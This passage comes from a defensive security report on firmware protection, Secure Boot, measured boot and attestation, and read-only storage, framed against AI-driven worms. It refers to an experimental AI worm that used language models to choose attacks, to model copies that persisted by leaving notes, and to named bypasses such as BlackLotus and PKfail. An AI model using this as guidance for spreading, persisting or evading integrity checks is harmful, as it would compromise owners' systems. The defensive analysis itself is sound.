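Owners can inspect the locks directly with CHIPSEC, a free tool that Intel released in 2014. It reads a PC's lock settings and reports any that the firmware has left open. An organisation with a few standard models would learn more about its own risk by checking one machine of each model after every firmware update than from an industry average. The tool checks only known locks, however, and will not detect a flaw in the code behind a closed lock.

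### Published ways around the protection

The simplest known bypass is to write to flash memory that the firmware has left unlocked. The attacker needs at least administrator rights. A firmware update can fix this by closing the lock, if the manufacturer provides one.

A second class of flaws is in the firmware's own privileged code. Even correctly closed locks can fail if an attacker takes over code that has permission to open them. In July 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that publishes security flaws, described four such flaws in Gigabyte's motherboards. The firmware-security company Binarly had found them and counted more than 240 affected models. An attacker who already had administrator rights could run code in system management mode and disable flash protections. Gigabyte issued new firmware for supported models, but some boards were too old to receive it.

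Attackers can also target privileged firmware over the network, without first compromising the machine. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-97631, in EDK II, the open-source code on which most hardware makers build their UEFI firmware. It affects machines that load their operating system over a network, which companies commonly do when they set up servers in bulk. An attacker has to reach the machine during the short time it is loading and must know its exact firmware version to do more than crash it. In Google's laboratory, the flaw allowed a machine to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on.

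Write protection does not prevent that kind of attack, because the intruder's code runs in memory and need not change the flash chip's contents. A check of the stored image would therefore find nothing wrong. *Peacock* (2026) describes a monitoring system that records what the firmware does during start-up and sends the record to another machine to be examined. The developers tested the system against known UEFI malware and report that it helped detect several kinds of tampering.

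Language models can find firmware flaws that people have missed, including the EDK II flaw, which went unnoticed for 18 years. Google's security team found it in May 2026 with a system based on its Gemini models, and a research model at Anthropic found it separately in September, working only from the source code. TianoCore, the project responsible for EDK II, published the flaw and a fix in October, but by 1 December manufacturers were still delivering the corrected firmware one server model at a time. According to The Hacker News, the package containing the flaw had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. None of the worm experiments tested whether a model small enough to travel with a worm could find such flaws.

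AI is also finding flaws faster than maintainers repair them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. Most of that software is not firmware, and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. But fixes are likely to reach firmware more slowly than ordinary software, since each hardware maker has to build and test its own version.

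A person who opens the case can bypass most software-controlled locks by connecting a programming device to the flash chip and rewriting it without going through the chipset. A separate chip that checks the firmware at start-up may still detect the change. A worm would need a person's help to do this, so the risk is greater for equipment in unlocked or unstaffed places and for hardware that an attacker can intercept before delivery.

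Stolen signing keys are the hardest problem to repair. In 2023 the ransomware group Money Message broke into the Taiwanese manufacturer MSI and published internal files. Binarly found private firmware-signing keys for 57 MSI products and private Boot Guard keys for 116 in those files. A manufacturer can replace an ordinary signing key through an update, but Boot Guard relies on a key fingerprint that the manufacturer has permanently burned into the machine's fuses. MSI therefore cannot withdraw the most basic of those keys from computers it has already sold.

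To exploit the leak, an attacker still needs control of one of those computers and a way to deliver malicious firmware to its flash. The checks that would normally reject that firmware may then accept it as MSI's own. A physical write-protect switch would still block the update, since it does not depend on any key.

### The other writable chips in a server

Malicious firmware can hide in several other parts of a server, and the baseboard management controller (BMC) is the most attractive to attackers. It has its own network connection and works even while the main computer is off. Administrators use it to restart the server, install an operating system and update firmware remotely. An attacker who controls the BMC can do the same, and security programs on the main computer may not detect it.

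In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC software that the American company AMI supplies to many server manufacturers. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, let anyone who could reach the BMC's management interface over the network take control without a password. Products from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack were confirmed as affected. AMI had a patch ready, but each manufacturer had to include it in its own firmware. In June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, the first BMC flaw to appear there. CISA did not say who was using it or against whom.

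One of the affected products, HPE's Cray XD670, is an eight-GPU server for AI work, the kind of machine an AI worm most needs. The flaw let an attacker take control of a BMC through software that was running normally, so checking the stored firmware at start-up would not have kept the attacker out. Keeping management interfaces on a separate network, as administrators are usually told to do, would have prevented most attackers from reaching the flaw.

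Signature checks on firmware updates are themselves software and can have flaws. In September 2025, Binarly reported two flaws in how some Supermicro BMCs verified updates, either of which could let a malicious image pass as genuine. One bypassed Supermicro's January fix for an earlier flaw. The other also defeated the BMC's root of trust, which was supposed to catch altered firmware at start-up. Both attacks required administrator access to the BMC, and Supermicro responded with new firmware.

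Attackers have already put malware in BMC firmware. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, which infected the management controller of HPE servers and repeatedly wiped their disks. It also interfered with firmware updates while making the controller report that they had succeeded.

Firmware changes on a rented server can also reach the next customer, who receives the same hardware. In 2019 Eclypsium rented a server from IBM's cloud service, made a harmless change to the BMC firmware and returned the machine. When it obtained the same server again, the change was still there, although IBM had removed an extra user account the researchers had added. IBM responded by rewriting all BMC firmware between customers.

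Drives and network cards have received less attention. In 2015 Kaspersky reported that a highly skilled espionage group it called Equation could replace the firmware of hard drives from about a dozen brands. The malware survived disk formatting, but Kaspersky found it on very few victims' machines. In 2020 Eclypsium found components that accepted unsigned firmware, including a Lenovo laptop's touchpad, an HP laptop's camera, and a Broadcom network chip used in servers. The remedy is for the component to check signatures itself, but a buyer usually cannot add that check afterwards.

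Firmware protection varies among accelerators. Nvidia has required signatures on important parts of its GPUs' firmware since 2014, which should stop malware from replacing those parts unless it has a signing key or can exploit a flaw in the signature check. A modern AI server also contains many chips besides the GPUs, and locking the BIOS chip does not ensure that any of them is secure.

### Independent root-of-trust chips

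The industry has responded by moving the checking to a small, separate chip that does little else. This chip has less code to attack than a full BMC and can finish its work before the main processor runs anything. *Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations* adds that the protection that comes with the processor covers only part of the machine. A separate chip can watch both the BIOS flash and the BMC's flash.

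Large cloud companies built their own security chips to protect server firmware. Google's Titan, announced in 2017, sits between a server's start-up flash and the processor, and checks the firmware before letting the server start. Microsoft published a similar design, Cerberus. In Amazon's Nitro system, a security chip controls access to the server's firmware storage, so software on the main processor cannot update the firmware. Updates arrive through a separate controller on Amazon's network. A worm in the customer's software therefore cannot reach the firmware, even with full control of the main processor, unless the Nitro components have a flaw.

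OpenTitan and Caliptra are comparable designs that others can use. Google started OpenTitan in 2019 with the British non-profit lowRISC. The project publishes the complete design of a root-of-trust chip so that outsiders can inspect it, and the Taiwanese company Nuvoton has developed a chip from it for Chromebooks. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a block of circuitry that designers build into a larger chip, such as a processor or a GPU. It identifies the chip and records which firmware the chip started. This could extend checks to accelerators and network cards, which a guard on the BIOS flash does not cover. But Caliptra mainly provides trustworthy evidence about the firmware, so the surrounding system still has to block or repair a bad image.

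A root-of-trust chip can itself have flaws. In 2019 the security company Red Balloon showed that an attacker with full control of certain Cisco devices could alter their Trust Anchor, the same kind of protection that the compromised firewalls of 2025 lacked. The anchor ran on a reprogrammable chip, and its configuration file was in flash memory that software could rewrite. More than a hundred products needed fixes. Buyers therefore have reason to ask where a root of trust keeps its own code and who can change it. The first code that a root of trust runs is often in ROM, which removes this weakness but makes any flaw in that code permanent.

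### When a worm leaves firmware alone

A worm can spread without altering firmware. The Toronto worm spread through most of its test network with no reported attempt to hide in firmware, and firmware locks would not have stopped it from exploiting flaws in ordinary software.

Locked firmware leaves the disk writable, so malware there can still survive a restart until the administrator finds it or reinstalls the system. But with the firmware locked, the administrator can be confident that reinstalling will remove the malware. Otherwise, the owner of a machine that an intruder has fully controlled may have to rewrite each chip by hand or discard the hardware.

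That assurance matters most after a large outbreak. An organisation can reinstall a thousand computers over the network from one clean copy if their firmware still works and is genuine. It cannot do so if the worm also carried a payload like CIH's, which left machines unable to start. Replacing or reprogramming a thousand main boards could take far longer than reinstalling the software, especially if the machines are old and the manufacturer no longer stocks the boards.

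## Measured boot and remote attestation

After reinstalling a thousand computers, an administrator still has to find out which of them started cleanly, and can't rely on the operating system's answer because malware that ran before it can falsify that answer. Secure Boot and measured boot both examine code before it runs, but Secure Boot blocks code without an accepted signature, while measured boot only records a fingerprint for another machine to check later. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes Secure Boot as building a chain of trust and measured boot as building a chain of measurements.

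### How Secure Boot decides what to run

A PC with Secure Boot keeps two lists in its firmware storage. The allowed list contains certificates and fingerprints of acceptable boot software, and the forbidden list contains those that the firmware must reject even if the signature is valid. A boot loader runs only if it matches the first list and not the second. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* explains who can change the lists. The Platform Key is the top-level key and usually belongs to the hardware maker. Its holder approves one or more key exchange keys, and anyone who holds one of those, as Microsoft does on most PCs, can change both lists.

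Microsoft also signs boot software for other organisations. Linux distributions update their boot loaders too often to send each version to Microsoft, so they use a shim, a small program that Microsoft signs once. The shim contains the distribution's own certificate and uses it to check the next program. One Microsoft signature can therefore allow many programs that Microsoft never examined to run. WeLiveSecurity describes old shims that accept from fewer than ten to nearly a hundred other programs.

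Measured boot can show the owner of a network which boot loader a machine ran, including an old version with a known flaw. Secure Boot does not provide this evidence. The old version still has a valid signature, so Secure Boot will let it run unless somebody has put it on that machine's forbidden list.

### How the TPM builds its record

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores boot fingerprints and signs reports of them. It may be a separate chip, a block inside the processor, or firmware in a protected part of the processor. Each fingerprint is a hash, a fixed-length number computed from the code. Changing even one bit of the code changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write different code with the same hash under a modern hash function such as SHA-256.

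The first trusted code, ideally held in ROM, hashes the next stage of the start-up process and sends the result to the TPM before passing control to that stage. Each stage then does the same for the next until the operating system is running. Malware in any stage can therefore run only after the previous stage has recorded it.

Software cannot write a chosen value into the TPM's boot registers. It can only extend them, which means that the TPM combines the existing value with the new measurement:

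new register = H(old register followed by the measurement)

H stands for the hash function. The boot registers return to their starting value when the machine restarts. A TPM has 24 registers. The industry standard reserves numbers 0 to 7 for the platform and 8 to 15 for the operating system (Lacko and Švenda, 2026, *TPMSpy*). A firmware change should show up in register 0 or 1, and a changed boot loader in register 4.

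To see why the order and content of every stage matter, suppose that H were a much simpler function that multiplied the old register by 7, added the measurement and kept the last two digits. On a genuine machine, the three stages have the measurements 12, 34 and 56. On a second machine, malware has altered stage two, changing its measurement to 35.

| Step | Genuine machine | Machine with altered stage two |
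|---|---|---|
| Power on | 0 | 0 |
| After measuring stage one | 12 | 12 |
| After measuring stage two | 7 × 12 + 34 = 118, so 18 | 7 × 12 + 35 = 119, so 19 |
| After measuring stage three | 7 × 18 + 56 = 182, so 82 | 7 × 19 + 56 = 189, so 89 |

Stage three is identical on both machines, but the final values differ, and they would still differ after any number of further identical stages. However, the altered stage two controls the measurement of stage three, so it could submit a false number. With this toy function, submitting 49 instead of 56 would bring the register back to 82. A real hash function prevents this because malware would have to find a measurement that turned its wrong register value into one particular 256-bit number, which would take about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts.

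### Asking a machine for a signed report

A register value by itself would prove little to another machine, since malware could send the value that a clean computer would have. Remote attestation solves this with a signature. The verifier, the machine that decides whether to trust the computer, first sends it a fresh random number. The computer's TPM signs the chosen register values together with that number. If malware replayed an old report from when the computer was clean, the report would contain the wrong number and the verifier would reject it.

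The verifier also has to confirm which machine signed a report. *Peacock* describes two keys for this. Every TPM has an endorsement key, with a manufacturer's certificate that identifies the TPM as genuine, but the TPM cannot sign reports with it. The TPM creates a separate attestation key for signing, and the verifier has to check that this key belongs to the TPM of the machine in question. Otherwise, an infected machine might submit a clean machine's report as its own.

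The machine sends the signed registers with an event log that lists the individual measurements. The log is an ordinary file that malware could edit, so the verifier recalculates the register values from its entries and checks that they match the signed ones. It can then compare each entry with a list of known good hashes to find any component that doesn't match.

A network can restrict access to computers that pass attestation. When a computer starts, the switch or remote-access gateway connects it only to the verifier. If the report matches the expected measurements, the switch or gateway gives the computer access to the rest of the network. Otherwise, the computer stays on a separate repair network until somebody inspects it. Malware in the firmware or boot loader cannot lift this restriction by taking over the computer, because other equipment enforces it.

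Refusing network access to machines that fail attestation can limit lateral movement, even though it leaves the malware running. It would also cut an AI worm off from a language model on another machine, which most copies of the Toronto worm needed to choose new attacks. But the network has to restrict traffic between neighbouring computers as well as to its servers, or two machines on the same switch could still infect each other. The verifier and the network equipment also need strong protection, since a worm that controlled either could admit infected machines.

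Many personal computers use the registers without any verifier. Lacko and Švenda note that Windows and Linux can have the TPM release the key to an encrypted disk only if the measurements match. If someone has altered the boot loader, the computer asks for a recovery key instead of unlocking the disk. This protects the data on that disk but not the rest of the network.

### What the measurements miss

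The Toronto worm ran as an ordinary program on operating systems that had already started. If its targets had used measured boot, the registers that record start-up would have held the expected values on every infected machine, and a verifier checking only those registers would have admitted them all. Repeating the check an hour later would not have helped, because the new signature would have covered the same start-up measurements.

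Runtime measurement extends the record beyond start-up. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), for example, can hash program files as the system opens them and add the results to register 10. If a worm copies a new program to the disk and runs it, that program's hash can appear in the next report. A verifier could treat any unfamiliar hash as an alarm on an industrial computer that runs the same few programs for years, but this would cause many false alarms on an office workstation, where people often install and update software.

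IMA hashes files, so it does not record code that an exploit places directly in a running program's memory. It also cannot detect when an approved program is doing something harmful. This matters against an AI worm because a language model can do much of its work by sending commands to administrative tools already on the machine, and the hashes of those tools would stay correct.

The list of good values needs constant upkeep, because every legitimate update to the firmware, boot loader or kernel changes at least one measurement. An administrator must add the new value before the first updated machine requests admission, or healthy machines will be locked out. In a factory or waterworks, the operator may prefer to raise an alarm and still admit a machine whose measurements don't match, but then attestation no longer stops a worm from spreading.

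Lacko and Švenda show that it can be hard even to learn the right values. They tested the 2020 to 2025 versions of systemd, a widely used Linux component, in virtual machines with a simulated TPM. They started each version 1,000 times and recorded every message between the machine and the TPM. The registers that systemd used changed between versions. One of its programs began measuring the kernel's start-up options in 2016, but the developers did not document this until 2021. Some later measurements, including all those from IMA, were missing from the standard event log because the system kept them in separate files. A verifier with only the standard log could not account for the signed values and might reject a healthy machine.

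Measured boot can't reveal a component that runs without being measured, because the log and the registers still agree.

The chain of measurements also depends on the code that takes the first one, which usually begins by hashing itself. If an attacker could replace this code, the replacement could send the TPM the original's hash and then falsify every later measurement. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* therefore places the first measuring code in read-only memory. Measured boot is a poor substitute for write-protected firmware because its measurements can be trusted only to the extent that the code that starts it is protected.

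### BlackLotus and the slow work of revocation

In March 2023, ESET reported that BlackLotus was the first bootkit found in actual use that could bypass Secure Boot on a fully updated Windows 11 computer. A bootkit is malware that takes control before the operating system loads. BlackLotus, which was sold to criminals for $5,000, included an old Windows boot loader with a flaw known as Baton Drop. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022, but Secure Boot still accepted the old version because its signature was valid and it was not on the revocation list.

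The attacker needs administrator rights or physical access, according to Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023). That is a real obstacle to attacking a person's laptop, but it would be less of one for a worm like Toronto's, which gained administrator rights on most of its targets.

In May 2023, Microsoft released its first protection against a second flaw that BlackLotus used, but left it switched off. Once an owner turns it on, the computer permanently rejects old boot loaders, including those on recovery disks and installation media, even if the disk is reformatted. Some machines' firmware also could not apply the change correctly. Microsoft therefore asked organisations to test one machine of each type first, and introduced theprotection in several voluntary stages. It promised at least six months' warning before making the protection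 compulsory, and by August 2026 it had not announced a date.

The forbidden list is also small, typically limited to 32 kilobytes, according to WeLiveSecurity. It reports that blocking boot loaders affected by a single flaw in 2020, BootHole in the Linux boot loader GRUB 2, took about 10 kilobytes for 150 hashes and three certificates. Since April 2024, Microsoft has planned to reject all boot loaders signed under its 2011 Windows certificate instead of listing the faulty ones individually. Newer Windows and Linux boot loaders also carry version numbers. The machine stores the lowest acceptable number and rejects anything older, which takes far less space than a list of hashes.

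A verifier could reject an old Windows boot loader more easily than Secure Boot can. The old boot loader has a different hash from the current one, so the register for boot loaders will hold a different value before the old one runs. The administrator can remove the old hash from the verifier's list in a few seconds, with no storage limit and no risk that a thousand computers will fail to start. This only works if the verifier accepts specific hashes. If it accepts anything with a Microsoft signature, it will accept the old boot loader, as Secure Boot did.

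These delays give attackers years to reuse a flaw. The BlackX bootkit of October 2026 still relies on the Baton Drop flaw, almost five years after Microsoft patched it.

### Other published failures

LogoFAIL, which Binarly published in December 2023, is a group of flaws in the firmware code that displays the manufacturer's logo at start-up. On models that read the logo from writable storage, an attacker with administrator rights could replace it with an image file that made the firmware run the attacker's code. Hundreds of models from several manufacturers used the faulty image code, and each manufacturer had to supply new firmware. The attack changes the logo file but not the firmware's code, so a check that hashes only code does not detect it. A year later, Binarly found a LogoFAIL exploit in Bootkitty, a Linux bootkit that trainees in South Korea had created.

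PKfail was a failure of key management. In July 2024 Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models from companies including Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro had gone on sale with test Platform Keys from the firmware supplier AMI. The keys were labelled as not to be trusted or shipped. The private half of one key had leaked. Anyone who had it and administrator rights on an affected machine could approve new signing keys and so make Secure Boot accept malware. The remedy is a firmware update that replaces the Platform Key. Measured boot offers some protection because the firmware also records measurements of Secure Boot's keys and lists in register 7. An added certificate would change the register's value, even though Secure Boot would report no problem.

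In September 2025 ESET described HybridPetya, ransomware that resembles the NotPetya worm. It encrypts the disk's index of files during start-up, which makes the files inaccessible. One version gets past Secure Boot through a flaw in a recovery program that Microsoft had signed for another company. Microsoft added the faulty program to Secure Boot's list of forbidden software in January 2025, so computers with that update block it. ESET had seen no attacks with HybridPetya and found no sign that it could spread across networks as NotPetya did.

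Attackers can also target the TPM itself. On many machines it is a separate chip, and someone with physical access can probe the wires between it and the processor. Lacko and Švenda cite attacks that read the traffic on these wires, including some that reset the chip and fed it false measurements. Researchers have extracted disk keys from laptops by probing these wires. Requiring a PIN at start-up or encrypting the traffic makes this harder, and a TPM inside the processor has no exposed wires. In 2023, though, researchers broke into AMD's firmware-based TPMs by disturbing the processor's power supply.

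A worm cannot attach a probe, so these physical attacks matter mainly for stolen machines and unstaffed sites. A flaw that Seunghun Han and colleagues reported in 2018 is more relevant to malware. Some computers failed to protect the TPM's state properly when they went to sleep, so an attacker who already controlled the operating system could reset the registers and forge clean measurements. Manufacturers fixed the flaw with firmware updates.

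### Bypasses published in 2026

In July 2026, ESET's Martin Smolár described 11 forgotten shims that Microsoft had signed years earlier. They came from Linux distributions, diagnostic programs and other tools. Malware could bring its own copy of a shim to any machine that accepted Microsoft's 2011 certificate for third-party software, even if none of those tools was installed there. ESET had reported the shims to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in February, and Microsoft put them on the forbidden list on 9 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8863* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists the precondition as administrator rights or some other ability to change the start-up process.

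Nobody knows how many more such shims exist. Since 2017, volunteers have reviewed new shims in public before Microsoft signs them, but there is no complete record of the earlier ones.

CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) describes a similar problem in boot programs from several hardware makers. STAR Labs' *Windows Boot Loader* (2026) and *Windows Secure Boot* (2026) report flaws in Windows itself, and both list the flaws as not exploited.

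| Published in 2026 | Affected | What the attacker needs | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Windows boot loader, CVE-2026-0390 | High privileges on the machine | Microsoft update |
| June | Windows Secure Boot, CVE-2026-48570 | High privileges on the machine | Microsoft update |
| June | 11 old shims, CVE-2026-8863 and CVE-2026-10797 | Administrator rights or control of the start-up process | Update to the forbidden list |
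| June | Boot programs signed by several hardware makers | A machine that accepts the maker's certificate | Update to the forbidden list |

CERT/CC lists Gigabyte products and Cisco's UCS servers among those affected by flaws involving the UEFI Shell, a command-line tool that runs before the operating system. Servers depend on Secure Boot too, although Cisco says its other products do not rely on it for their hardware chain of trust.

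All these cases are hard to fix because the faulty program is still dangerous after an update replaces it. An attacker can put the old copy back, and its signature will still be valid. The owner is safe only once the machine also rejects that copy.

### Boot-loader flaws found with AI

Microsoft reported in March 2025 that its researchers had used Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security work, to help find 20 flaws in open-source boot loaders. Eleven were in GRUB 2, which starts most Linux systems, and nine were in U-Boot and Barebox, which are common in embedded devices. An attacker could have used some of the GRUB 2 flaws to bypass Secure Boot. Exploiting the U-Boot and Barebox flaws would probably have required physical access. The developers of all three boot loaders had released fixes in February.

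The assistant still needed expert supervision. When the researchers asked it for the five most pressing problems in one part of the code, three were false alarms and a fourth was not exploitable. The fifth was real, and they used it to look for similar mistakes elsewhere. They estimated that the assistant had saved them about a week.

AI systems have since become much better at this work, as their discovery of the 18-year-old EDK II flaw shows. People and AI systems will probably keep finding flaws in boot code for some time. In July 2026 The Hacker News reported six more flaws, in U-Boot, that could let a malicious image crash a device or run code at start-up.

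Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if they also revoke the old versions quickly. The programs that ESET's 11 shims accept date from 2013 to 2025, and many contain flaws that have been public for years. An AI worm would not need to find a new flaw if it had a usable exploit for one of these and a machine whose forbidden list was out of date.

### The 2026 certificate change

Three of the Microsoft certificates that Secure Boot uses date from 2011 and expired in 2026. Microsoft began replacing them with certificates issued in 2023, which every affected machine had to store in its firmware.

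| Certificate from 2011 | Expired | What Microsoft can no longer sign with it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June 2026 | Changes to the forbidden list |
| Microsoft Corporation UEFI CA | 27 June 2026 | Other organisations' boot software, such as shims |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | October 2026 | New Windows boot loaders |

Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a machine without the new certificates still starts and installs ordinary Windows updates after the old ones expire. It can no longer receive new boot loaders or additions to its forbidden list, so its protection weakens as researchers find new flaws. Cybersecurity Help's *Security Feature Bypass in Microsoft Secure Boot Certificate Expiration* (2026) lists the expiry itself as a low-severity vulnerability, CVE-2026-21265.

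The expiry did not make Secure Boot stricter either. Firmware ignores the expiry date when it checks a signature, as WeLiveSecurity points out, so anything signed under the old certificates still runs unless it or its certificate is on the forbidden list. The old shims would have remained usable after 27 June if Microsoft had not revoked them.

Most of the available evidence on how the certificate change went is qualitative. Windows Latest's *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (2026) reports that Microsoft's engineers said on 4 June that the "vast majority" of systems with available diagnostic data would qualify for the automatic update that month. That statement covers eligibility rather than completed updates, and it excludes computers that send Microsoft no diagnostic data. On 24 October, Maldonado's *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad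 se resiente* (2026) reported that all the 2011 certificates had expired and that computers without the replacements were still starting but no longer receiving boot patches.

Firmware that HP released in April caused some of its business laptops and workstations to fail to start, or to prompt repeatedly for the disk's recovery key, when they tried to apply the new certificates. HP later issued corrected firmware. In June, Microsoft (2026) described two groups of computers that could not yet update. It had paused the update for the first group because of known faults and was waiting for new firmware from the manufacturers. The second group could not take the automatic update at all, in some cases because the manufacturer no longer supported the model.

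Ubuntu's *[SRU] fwupd backports for KEK and db updates*, a bug report from February 2026, states that the change would also affect every Ubuntu machine using Secure Boot, because Microsoft's old third-party certificate covered Ubuntu's shim. Ubuntu and other Linux distributions chose to deliver the new certificates through fwupd, an open-source program for updating firmware. The fwupd project had previously delivered more than 10 million updates to the forbidden list, with a success rate above 99%. That is encouraging, but the new certificates are a different kind of update, and even a 1% failure rate would mean 100,000 failures in 10 million attempts.

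Machines that are old, out of support or cut off from the internet are the most likely to miss the change, and operational technology includes many of each kind. An administrator can update an isolated computer by hand if the maker has supplied suitable firmware. The certificates and the forbidden list must also be in storage that the firmware can rewrite. A switch that locked the entire flash chip would protect them from malware, but someone would have to visit the machine and unlock the chip for each revocation.

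## Read-only storage and physical write switches

Most malware that survives a restart keeps its files on the computer's disk, which locking the firmware does not protect. An owner can also make the disk read-only, or remove it and start the computer from another source. How well this works depends on whether a physical barrier, another machine or the computer's own software blocks changes.

### From optical discs to checked disk images

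A mask ROM gives the strongest protection, but it is impractical for an operating system that needs monthly corrections. A write-once disc, such as a DVD-R, protects almost as well because the drive's laser makes permanent marks in a layer of dye. Until the owner closes ("finalises") the disc, however, a recording drive can add files and may be able to damage existing ones. It is therefore safest to use a finalised disc in a read-only drive. Each update then requires making a new disc and taking it to the machine.

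A hardware write blocker connects between a computer and its disk, where it passes on read requests and blocks write requests. Forensic investigators use one to copy a suspect's disk without altering the evidence. Malware on the computer cannot turn the blocker off if the blocker accepts no commands from the computer to change its settings. The blocker usually runs its own firmware, which could have faults, but it does one simple job and has little code to attack.

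With network boot, a computer loads its operating system from a server each time it starts and may have no disk at all. The server rejects any attempt to change the stored copy, even by malware with full control of the client. The owner can update hundreds of machines by replacing one image. But the server runs ordinary software, and a worm that took it over could give every client an infected system at the next restart. Each client should check a signature on what it receives, because another machine on the network might answer in the server's place. The 18-year-old EDK II flaw was in firmware code for network boot.

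The weakest of these methods leaves the disk writable and checks what the computer reads from it. Linux does this with a kernel feature called dm-verity. It hashes each small block of data on the disk and arranges the hashes in a tree, combining neighbouring hashes into new ones until a single root hash covers the whole disk. The maker of the system image can sign that root hash.

A disk with four blocks can show how this works. The toy function from the TPM example can combine two hashes by multiplying the left one by 7, adding the right one, and keeping the last two digits of the sum.

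| Step | Original disk | Disk with block 3 altered |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the four blocks | 12, 34, 56, 78 | 12, 34, 57, 78 |
| Combine blocks 1 and 2 | 7 × 12 + 34 = 118, so 18 | 18 |
| Combine blocks 3 and 4 | 7 × 56 + 78 = 470, so 70 | 7 × 57 + 78 = 477, so 77 |
| Combine both results into the root | 7 × 18 + 70 = 196, so 96 | 7 × 18 + 77 = 203, so 3 |

The signed root is 96, so the computer rejects block 3 when it tries to read it. The check requires only block 3 and two stored numbers, 78 and 18, so the computer doesn't need to read the rest of the disk. If malware also replaced the stored 70 with 77, the root would still come out as 3, and malware cannot sign a new root without the maker's key.

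The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* gives an example with 32,768 blocks of 4,096 bytes, or 128 MB. One block can hold 128 hashes, so the hash tree needs 256 blocks at its lowest level, 2 at the next and 1 at the top. The tree adds less than 1% to the storage space, and checking any block takes at most four hash calculations.

dm-verity cannot confirm that the root hash is genuine, so the hash has to come from a start-up process that checks signatures or from a trusted device such as a CD. Malware with administrator rights may be able to overwrite the disk directly. The damaged blocks will then fail the check, so malware can stop the computer from working but cannot hide in the protected image. Malware that controls the running kernel can also bypass the check, but only until the next clean start.

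Some settings weaken this protection. According to the Linux kernel documentation, one logs altered blocks but still lets the system read them. Another checks each block only the first time the computer reads it, which reduces the work on slow devices but misses changes made while the machine is running. Buyers should ask suppliers who promise dm-verity how they have configured it.

| Form | What protects the contents | Hardware-enforced? |
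|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM | The layout of the chip | Yes |
| Finalised write-once disc in a read-only drive | Permanent marks, and a drive that cannot record | Yes |
| Disk behind a write blocker | A separate device on the cable | Yes, while the blocker is in place |
| Network boot | Software on the server | No |
| dm-verity | The kernel, using a signed root hash | No |

Write protection is enforced by hardware only if the physical switch controls the circuit that writes. The small write-protect tab on a full-size SD card is not connected to the card's electronics. The card reader detects the tab's position and reports it to the computer, where software determines whether to block writes. Malware that controls this software can ignore the tab. Some USB sticks have a switch wired to the stick's own controller, which is better because the controller blocks writes regardless of the computer's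 commands.

### A laptop that stores nothing

*State considered harmful* (Rutkowska, 2015) proposed a laptop with no storage of its own. Joanna Rutkowska, a security researcher who founded the Qubes operating system, used "state" to mean anything a machine retains without power. She argued that mixing state with the hardware lets malware survive a reinstallation, lets a dishonest seller deliver an infected machine, gives malware somewhere to keep stolen secrets, and leaves serial numbers that can identify the owner. Owners can't easily check for any of this, because a chip that reports its own contents may report them falsely.

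Her design moves all of it to a "trusted stick" that the owner carries. The stick supplies the firmware and operating system as read-only and keeps the user's files in a writable, encrypted partition. Software cannot update the read-only part unless the owner operates a physical switch on the stick. The owner can also plug the stick into another computer and inspect its contents.

Rutkowska acknowledged several practical difficulties. An ordinary USB stick could not supply the firmware, because a processor has not yet started its USB controller or main memory when it powers on. The stick would need a real flash chip, or a programmable chip that responds just as quickly. Several components would have to share that chip over a connection poorly suited to sharing. She did not know whether the Management Engine, a separate processor inside Intel's chips, would run if it could not write to its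 flash. An internal disk would be acceptable only if it had no flash memory for its own firmware and loaded open firmware from the stick.

She also advised against separate graphics chips because they usually have their own flash memory. The original design therefore can't be used for GPU servers, the machines an AI worm most needs.

The proposal mainly addressed tampered hardware and malware hidden in firmware. Rutkowska concedes that malware in an insecure operating system could still steal data and send it over the internet, almost cancelling the benefit. Encryption protects the user's partition from a thief, but a worm that runs while the owner is logged in can also write files there like any other program.

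In the mailing-list post *Understanding state can be important*, Young (2015) pointed to a simpler arrangement already in use. SecureDrop, which news organisations use to receive documents from anonymous sources, recommended physically removing the internal storage and network hardware from the computer used to read them. The computer starts from a USB stick instead. Malware then has no internal disk to hide on, but it could still hide in the firmware chips on the board.

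### The data that must stay writable

The main gap in all these methods is that a useful computer has to record things. Its owner can lock the programs, but the following have to change:

- **Settings** include network addresses, user accounts and scheduled tasks. Some of them decide which programs run at start-up.
- **Credentials** change whenever someone replaces a password or a key. A worm that has stolen a valid password can also return after a restart without having stored anything on the machine.
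- **Databases** are often the reason the machine exists, as with a hospital's patient records. Malware can encrypt or falsify them however well the owner has protected the programs. A malicious record can also exploit a flaw in the program that reads it, every time the program does so.
- **Logs** show investigators what happened. The computer can send them to another machine, but that machine then has to store them.

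One remedy is to hold all changes in working memory and discard them at each restart. This suits an information kiosk or a display that only shows readings, but not a patient database. Another is to tell the operating system not to run programs from the writable part of the disk. An administrator can cancel this software rule, and it does not block every script, because an approved program may read a script as data and then run its commands.

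Language models make the line between programs and data harder to draw. An ordinary text file does nothing until a program is written to act on it. But a language model may treat any text it reads as an instruction, so a note, log entry or saved message can have the effect of a program. The small models in Anthropic's tests did better at the set-up task when earlier copies had left them plain-text notes.

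### Instructions that survive in an agent's files

An AI agent is a program in which a language model runs commands, edits files and sends messages for its user. Write protection matters for agents because many keep their standing rules and memories in text files, which they reload at the start of each session.

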